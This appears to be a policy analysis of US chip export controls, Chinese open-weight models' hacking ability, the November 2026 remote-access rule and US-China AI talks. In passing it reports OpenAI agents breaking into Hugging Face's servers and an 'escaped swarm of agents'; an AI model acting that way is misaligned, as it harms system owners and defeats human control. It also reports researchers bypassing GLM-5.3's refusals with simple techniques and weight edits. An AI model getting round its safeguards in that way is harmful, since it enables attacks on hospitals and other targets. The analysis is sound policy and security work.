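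Anthropic's researchers got GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws. In one session, it combined several browser flaws into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, built an exploit from two publicly known flaws. The work took the model eight hours, needed 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

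It is harder to tell whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at carrying out a long attack on a network. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's scenarios, but the comparison there is with GPT-6 Astra, which is much newer than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's cyber index would place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview came out. AISI had also found that GLM-5.2 was further behind on network attacks than on short exercises. By August, China seems to have had a model near Mythos Preview's level at writing exploits, but it probably still lacked one as good at carrying out whole attacks.

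By then American laboratories had stronger models. In July the leading ones produced full exploits for about half of the ExploitBench flaws, compared with the 14 percent Anthropic later recorded for Mythos Preview, though the two sets of runs may not be fully comparable. Chinese laboratories can therefore reach the level of Mythos Preview while remaining several months behind American ones. The level matters as well as the gap, because if a downloadable model can break into a hospital's network, the existence of a stronger model in California does little to protect the hospital.

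### How compute makes a model better at hacking

A laboratory uses compute to train a model, to experiment with ways of training it, and to run it.

The compute for the first stage of training is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters used per token, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 H200s would finish the same training run in about ten days. A run 100 times larger would take those chips more than two and a half years, but 100,000 H200s could finish it in a little over three months.

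A chip shortage rules out the largest models first. A country with a modest supply can still train a good model by giving one laboratory enough chips, though this leaves fewer for its other laboratories.

US rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The H200's TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a Chinese laboratory would need more than two H200s to match the processing performance of one B200. It would also need more electricity, buildings and networking equipment.

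A model's hacking skill depends heavily on training done after the base model is built, in which it repeatedly attempts practice attacks and learns from those that work. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.AI built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2 and attributed all the improvement to more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments. The two models were announced two months apart. If Z.AI's account is right, a laboratory can make a model much better at attacking computers without the giant training runs that chip restrictions hinder most.

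Practice attacks still use a lot of chips, and so do the experiments to find out which practice helps. Engineers who lack the compute to test twenty training methods at once and keep the best have to guess more often. But practice attempts can run separately on several smaller groups of chips, so a company can more easily run them on whatever chips it can buy or rent.

An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by running it more often, so the capacity to run models matters. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate were 10 percent and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. That is close to the newer Mythos Preview's success rate for a single attempt. However, one success is weak evidence that Kimi K3's true rate is 10 percent, and ten failed intrusions against a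 real company would give defenders a good chance to notice.

AISI estimates that a full 100-million-token attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the Claude models it had tested. A country's chip supply therefore hardly limits a criminal who wants to attack one company. It matters more to a government that wants to run thousands of agents to search the world's software for flaws, or to a Chinese company that has to serve millions of ordinary customers with the same chips.

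### Where the restrictions leave gaps

China's own chipmakers supply some of the computing power that American companies are not allowed to sell there. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power this year as American firms. That shows how weak domestic production is, but it leaves out the imported chips, old stocks and rented machines that Chinese laboratories can also use. McGuire supports tighter controls, though Bessent agrees that Chinese chipmakers are years behind.

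The licensed H200s have so far had less effect than either critics or supporters of the sales expected, because Beijing objected to the purchases and, according to Bessent, Chinese companies ordered few. Chips that are approved but not delivered add nothing to Chinese laboratories' compute, so it would be wrong to attribute GLM-5.3 to these sales or to count all the approved chips in China's supply.

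Rented overseas capacity appears to matter more. Moonshot reportedly fears that losing its overseas compute would at least double the time between its major releases. This is among the best evidence that limited access to chips holds Chinese laboratories back, because it comes from people familiar with the companies. It also shows how much computing power the restrictions still allowed laboratories to rent abroad, at least until the remote-access rule of November.

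Chinese engineers have also learned to get more out of each chip, and distillation lets them benefit from some of the computation already done to train American models. V4-Pro's price suggests that DeepSeek can run it very cheaply, though the company may be selling below cost to win customers.

### How much of the lag comes from chips

In June Pukar Hamal, the founder of the American company SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the "bleeding-edge chips" and data to build a competitive frontier model (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026)). Less than two months later, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The Commerce Department had put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, so Z.AI developed the model under some of the strictest American controls.

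Chip restrictions may still have slowed Z.AI down, but nobody can observe how quickly it would have worked with unlimited chips. A lag of four to seven months could also come from having less money, less experience or poorer data. Most American companies have never built a frontier model either, even though they can buy any chip they can afford.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged that Moonshot was closer to American laboratories in the later stages of training than in pre-training, where compute matters most. This is some evidence that a chip shortage is holding Moonshot back, but distillation would produce the same pattern because it mainly helps with the later stages. Mowshowitz estimated that the model was at least four months behind overall, with six as his best guess.

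The lag seems to have shortened since 2025, which might suggest that the restrictions are failing. But months are a poor measure when the frontier is speeding up. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If g is the lag and d the doubling time, the leading models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

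r = 2^(g/d)

If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, China's 2025 lag of 6 to 10 months means the leading model could complete tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as the best Chinese model could. Today's lag of 4 to 7 months reduces that gap to 1.8 to 2.8 times, so China has caught up somewhat on this measure. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend. If the doubling time has fallen to three months, the gap today is 2.5 to 5 times, which is no improvement for China on 2025. AISI does not yet know whether the faster pace will last.

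Chip restrictions probably do delay Chinese frontier models. Moonshot's reported fears about losing overseas compute are better evidence of this than the size of the models' lag behind US ones. The delay is likely to be months. There is little evidence that tighter controls would produce the much longer delay McGuire hopes for, although the controls he wants have not yet been tried.

### What defenders can do with a few months

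The case for delay is stronger in cybersecurity than in most fields, because a repaired flaw is no longer useful to an attacker. Fasano and colleagues credit the defenders in Project Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Those defenders had almost five months between the announcement in April and the planned publication of GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Each extra month lets them repair more of these flaws and lets more companies install the repairs.

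Chip restrictions are only partly responsible for those months. Anthropic also chose not to release Mythos Preview to everyone. If it had put the model on general sale in April, ordinary criminals could have bought access, and an American lead over China would have done little to protect hospitals from them.

Sceptics can argue that the delay was too short to matter. Large organisations often take months to install security fixes, and some medical and industrial machines run for years on software that nobody updates. Axios also pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. On this view, Washington is giving up a good deal of Chinese goodwill to postpone a danger that will arrive anyway.

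That argument is persuasive for any one level of capability, but models keep improving. Even after China matches Mythos Preview, defenders benefit if American laboratories find the next kind of flaw first. Mowshowitz calls it "actively suicidal" to respond to better Chinese models by selling China the compute to build stronger ones. Selling more chips would probably shorten the warning time, and Beijing has publicly offered nothing in return that would lengthen it.

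The delay is still much less useful if nobody uses it to improve defenses. Washington would gain more by using a four-month lead to help hospitals and water companies install security fixes than by extending the lead to five months without helping them. The restrictions also can't secure a Chinese decision not to publish a dangerous model, which is the form of cooperation that would help most once such a model exists.

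### Why open weights matter for an agreement

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can never again monitor what all its users ask, close their accounts or improve the safeguards on every copy. Chip restrictions also lose most of their effect then. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes at one byte each, so it fits on a single server with eight H200s, which has about 1,130 gigabytes of memory. A criminal in Europe could rent such a server, perhaps from an American company, and run the Chinese model without using any of China's scarce chips.

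Safeguards inside the model do not solve this. Z.AI said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests and added systems to screen them, according to Baptista and Chen. But Irregular found that the model refused none of the attacks, and Anthropic bypassed its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic's researchers also altered the weights to make the model less likely to refuse, and it kept most of its ordinary abilities.

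Moonshot said in October that it had tried to remove hacking ability from Kimi K3.1 Pro by leaving cyber-related material out of its training. It planned to publish the model's weights by 4 November. According to company figures in The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0 percent on an internal cyber test, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the changes. It still did better than its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, and a skilled user might restore some of the lost ability with further training.

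Moonshot aimed to avoid publishing a model that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed American models set that frontier and are well ahead, so a Chinese company could publish a model considerably better than Mythos Preview and still meet this aim. A useful agreement would have to set a fixed level instead, such as a success rate on agreed tests, and the two governments would then have to decide how to raise it as defences improved.

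In October, Beijing proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. If officials treated posting model weights on a public website as an export, China could have a rule against releasing its most dangerous models before it had negotiated one with Washington, and it would have adopted the rule to protect its own interests.

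The United States would also have to accept limits, and it is not well prepared to do so. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models do not cover open-weight ones. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, against the OpenAI agents that broke into its servers, and a blanket ban on open models would have prevented this. A critic quoted by The Next Web replied that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. That is a reason to delay the few strongest models, but it gives little reason to ban the rest.

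Either government could easily tell whether a developer had broken a limit on publishing weights, but only after the model was out, when it would be too late. The developer would therefore have to test the model before release and let someone else see the results. Z.AI gave itself two weeks for this, with security partners it had chosen. An agreed delay of three months, with testers both countries accepted, would give defenders about as much time as chip restrictions plausibly do, without requiring Chinese companies to have fewer chips.

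## Have AI talks survived new chip restrictions?

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI soon after new chip restrictions several times since 2023, with mixed results. Whether talks can continue after a new restriction matters because an agreement on when to release dangerous models would take months to negotiate, and Washington might well tighten its restrictions again before the two sides finished.

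### Geneva, May 2024

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export restrictions by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries. A month later, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed to hold expert talks on AI risk.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the US delegation, which included Commerce officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, co-chaired for China, according to the Chinese readout translated by Geopolitechs (2024). He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the internet regulator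 and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Several of the Chinese bodies on these lists deal with technology, which complicates the usual explanation that the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats. However, it isn't public how much their representatives knew about advanced models. Geopolitechs pointed out a more revealing detail, that Beijing had put its North America department in charge instead of its arms control department. The North America department manages the whole relationship with Washington, so its officials would naturally treat chip restrictions as part of the conversation.

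Each side described how it was managing AI risks. The Americans also complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, though PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* noted that they did not publicly explain what they meant. The Chinese objected sternly to American "restrictions and pressure" in AI. The attendees who later spoke to the Los Angeles Times remembered the Chinese delegates turning quickly to export controls. Center gave a similar account in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), saying the Chinese officials were courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

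Chip restrictions were probably only part of the problem. Jake Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. He also thought they found extreme risks rather abstract, because Chinese companies were concentrating on practical uses of AI. If he is right, the Chinese delegates might have had little to say about runaway AI even without the restrictions.

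In its readout, China called the Geneva talks the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, so it evidently expected more. Neither government's statement gave a date for a second. The US presidential election was less than six months away, and Trump's team did not follow Sullivan's advice to continue the talks. In the meantime, officials also seem to have moved to a narrower subject. Former US diplomat Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, recalls that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. The chip dispute spoiled much of the first meeting, but there is little evidence that it prevented a second.

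### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

The two governments reached this understanding at a bad time for nuclear diplomacy. Beijing had put off a new round of arms control talks in July. Its Foreign Ministry cited American arms sales to Taiwan, though Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US*, suggests there may have been other reasons. The chip export restrictions were also still in force, so Beijing did not make lifting them a condition.

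It was easy to agree to, however. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the presidents made no formal agreement and that neither country's policy depended on the other's. Each already wanted people to control its nuclear weapons, so officials only had to negotiate the time and place of the presidents' statement. Neither government had to disclose how its command systems worked or let anyone check them. Incident notices would require much more of both governments, because they would have to reveal embarrassing accidents.

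Washington tightened the restrictions less than three weeks later. On 5 December, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the chip rules, published new controls on advanced computing and chipmaking in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS also added 140 entities in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the Entity List, according to Holland & Knight (2024).

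Beijing responded that month by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use all of these, and observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the chip controls, according to VOA (2026). Beijing is not known to have withdrawn the nuclear statement. It had little reason to, because doing so would have meant announcing that it might let a computer decide to launch a nuclear missile, and would not have cost American companies any money.

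### Restrictions and the trade truce

The next serious dispute over export controls was in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September, Washington's Affiliates Rule extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. On 9 October, Beijing announced broad new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi settled the dispute with a trade when they met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025), Washington suspended its rule until 9 November 2026 and Beijing suspended the October controls. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) lists a notice extending the American suspension.

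Minerals therefore gave Beijing a way to make Washington suspend an export restriction, which Chinese negotiators had failed to do by complaining at Geneva. Threatening to leave AI talks would put much less pressure on an American president than threatening to stop supplies to American factories. The AI talks may have survived partly because Beijing has this more effective way to respond and so has little need to sacrifice them.

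Washington then loosened one restriction. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in January 2026, replaced the presumption against selling H200-class chips to China with a case-by-case review. So when the two presidents agreed in May to hold a dialogue, the most recent major change in chip policy had favoured China.

The next two US steps, by contrast, were restrictive. On 31 May, twelve days after Beijing confirmed the planned dialogue, BIS issued guidance that Chinese-headquartered companies needed licences for advanced chips even when they operated outside China. The bureau told Quartz (2026) that it was only clarifying requirements in place since 2023. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its Fable and Mythos models. It later lifted the restriction on Fable but continued to limit Mythos 5 to approved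 American users. Neither step prevented the first session of the AI Dialogue in September. But Beijing had less reason to treat either as a new measure against China, because BIS had presented the guidance as a clarification and the model order applied to every foreign country.

### What the remote-access rule requires

The rule of 16 November 2026 was a harder test, because it threatened compute that Chinese laboratories were already using and came three days before the two presidents met. The 2023 controls had covered chips "for" a Chinese company, but didn't specify whether that included chips that someone else owned and rented out. BIS had earlier advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently rent them abroad, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest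 importers of American AI chips.

The main new control covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Subsidiaries count according to where their ultimate parent is based. The threshold applies to the computing power these companies can use, so a large data centre that rents them only a few machines can stay below it.

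BIS counts the combined power of "linked" data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's chips over several buildings. Chips already installed can also need a licence if their use changes. For example, an operator in Sweden that bought chips for a car company would need a US licence before renting them to a Chinese laboratory. A supplier must find out who the data centre's customers are, and if the centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the forbidden use.

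National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into hardware. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,832, so the number of chips at the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can provide 757 of these chips to companies covered by the rule and remain just below the threshold, while the 758th takes it over. With the rounded rating of 15,800, the answer is about 760. TechCrunch's figure of about 750, which The Vanguard USA repeated, is a slightly low approximation, since 750 chips come to 11.9 million TPP. Fewer of the newer chips are needed:

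| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |

An allowance of 757 H200s is small for a frontier laboratory, but still useful. Running at 40 percent of their rated speed, the chips could repeat the main training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about four months. They could also run 94 copies of GLM-5.3, at eight chips each. The rule therefore does little to stop a Chinese company from running a finished model for a modest number of users, but a company that wanted to train something much larger than V3 would need a licence. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule formally repeals, would have allowed each customer roughly 1,700 such chips a year without a licence, more than twice as many.

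BIS also believes that the 2023 controls already apply when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. For example, a centre in Malaysia that had 600 H200s and rented 400 to a Chinese laboratory would be well below the new threshold, but on BIS's reading its supplier would still have needed a licence. BIS has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, which probably surprised those that had relied on its earlier advice.

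### Five countries, the exemptions and the 90 days

Besides the control on data centres, the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are more likely to reach forbidden users. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, with its own exception for approved entities. BIS will decide applications case by case, considering American security and how well each country enforces export controls, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

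Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, do not need these country licences if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the chips. They are still subject to the control on data centres. An American cloud company could import 5,000 chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one before renting 1,000 H200s to a Chinese laboratory.

The control on data centres has its own exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a shop or social media service shows its users. The supplier must report the arrangement, and the system must not generate new content, so a chatbot would not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the exemption is uncertain, because BIS says in the preamble that operators serving these systems need a licence after 90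 days.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. Under this rule, a Chinese company could rent 10,000 chips in Texas but not in Thailand, though other American laws or a cautious data-centre operator might still prevent the Texas rental. This gap makes the rule look less like a complete blockade, but Beijing could hardly regard the United States as a secure place for Chinese laboratories to train their best models.

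Data centres that already provide this much power to covered companies have 90 days from publication to obtain a licence to continue. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* (2026) gives the publication date as 19 November, so the period ends on 17 February 2027. The bureau hasn't said how many of these licences it expects to grant.

A court might also limit the rule. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. A data centre operator could argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had that authority. Beijing therefore has some reason to wait and see how the rule works before responding.

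### Beijing's response

China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day that the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus and disrupted the semiconductor supply chain, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington "insist[s] on going its own way", but hoped to resolve the matter through consultation. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry promised "necessary steps" to protect China's interests, NDTV Profit reported. In the remarks quoted, neither ministry threatened to leave the AI Dialogue.

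The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety, and Bessent said afterwards that there was an understanding on military decisions. Beijing neither cancelled the meeting nor refused to discuss AI there. But China was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit, and cancelling a meeting between the two presidents would have hurt Xi far more than cancelling a session between officials.

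Beijing's handling of its minerals ban is better evidence of restraint. Beijing had suspended the 2024 ban as part of the truce that followed the Busan meeting, and it could have retaliated against the remote-access rule by letting the suspension expire on 27 November. Instead, the Commerce Ministry announced on 24 November that the suspension would continue until 27 January 2027. It also held off stricter reviews of graphite exports.

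Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, told VOA that this did not end China's export controls. Suppliers still need ordinary licences, and Beijing still forbids sales to the American military. She also noted that the extension lasts only two months and ends at about the same time as the trade truce. Beijing can therefore still threaten a ban in the truce negotiations.

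On 25 November, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners it accuses of having too much manufacturing capacity, including a 20 percent tariff on China. The next day, He Yadong of China's Commerce Ministry asked Washington to return to dialogue and reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Chinese ministries had used much the same language about the chip rule. Because this is a standard complaint, the November threat of countermeasures is weak evidence about what Beijing will do.

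The tariffs could threaten the AI Dialogue more than the chip rule, since the same officials run the dialogue and the trade negotiations. Beijing has several decisions to make in a short time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami, for the fourth time this year |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce ends unless the governments extend it |
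| 19 January | Public comments on the remote-access rule close |
| 27 January | China's suspension of its minerals ban ends |
| 17 February | Existing data centres need licences to keep providing covered companies with compute above the threshold |

The presidents could extend the truce when they meet in Miami, which would remove one reason for Beijing to retaliate in January. If they don't, and the tariffs take effect, Beijing may restrict minerals again or postpone official meetings. It would be hard to tell how much the chip rule had contributed to that decision.

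### What the record can prove

The clearest thing the record shows is that new chip restrictions do not automatically stop the two governments from talking about AI:

| American restriction | Official AI contacts that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2023: licences for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies in third countries | Biden and Xi agreed to AI talks in November, and officials met in May 2024 |
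| December 2024: new chip controls and 140 additions to the Entity List | No second Geneva round followed, and the governments revived the idea of AI talks only in spring 2026 |
| May 2026: guidance on licences for Chinese companies abroad | Officials held the first session of the AI Dialogue on 20 September |
| November 2026: remote-access rule | Trump and Xi met three days later and discussed AI, but no report has confirmed the session due that month |

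Only the December 2024 controls were followed by a long break in the talks, and the change of president explains that break better than the controls do. Alarm over Mythos probably did more to restart the talks than the easing of the H200 rules.

There are only four cases, and they are not independent, because a single decision in Washington or Beijing affected several of them. The restrictions also differed greatly in severity. Beijing tolerated guidance on existing rules, but that is weak evidence of what it would do if Moonshot lost all its overseas compute.

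Meeting is also much easier than exchanging information. Officials who intended to reveal nothing could still have travelled to Geneva or New York and read prepared statements. The two governments have not announced any incident notice or exchange of testing methods, though they might keep either confidential. A better sign would be an action that only shared information could explain, such as a Chinese company fixing a flaw after an American warning.

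Geneva is similarly limited evidence for critics who predict that the new talks will fail. It was one meeting under a different American president, when Chinese laboratories were less advanced, and it took place before Mythos and the escaped swarm of agents. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses, but both governments described a broader discussion of risk. Bessent and He Lifeng now have a more concrete subject to discuss, the incident channel.

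Center, who led the American diplomats at Geneva, told WVIA that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously, that Chinese leaders discuss safety more openly, and that the country's capable models have given it confidence. He also sees a reason for Beijing to stall, since it could let the United States struggle with the dangers of AI while Chinese companies sell their models around the world. Beijing could do this even if it attended every session.

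The trade truce makes it hard to tell why Beijing kept talking in November. Chinese officials may have thought, as Washington does, that AI safety should be separate from chips, or they may have wanted to avoid higher tariffs and preserve the meeting in Miami. If the second explanation is right, the AI Dialogue will survive only while Beijing values the truce, and a collapse of the truce in January could end the dialogue even if neither government had changed its mind about AI.

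Past breakdowns support some of this worry. None of the political crises that Kimmel blames for interrupting earlier talks was about chips. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, Beijing suspended even climate talks, in which it had its own interests. A quarrel over Taiwan could therefore damage the AI Dialogue more than another chip restriction would.

The most important gap in the record is whether officials met on 27 November, as UDN had reported they would. If they did, the AI Dialogue survived both the rule and the tariff announcement by at least one meeting. If they postponed the session, the cause might have been the rule, the tariffs or a scheduling problem. The rule's effect on Chinese companies will be much clearer after 17 February, when the transition ends. It would be far stronger evidence that the talks had survived than the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen if, at a session after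 that date, both sides brought their technical staff and exchanged something they had previously withheld.
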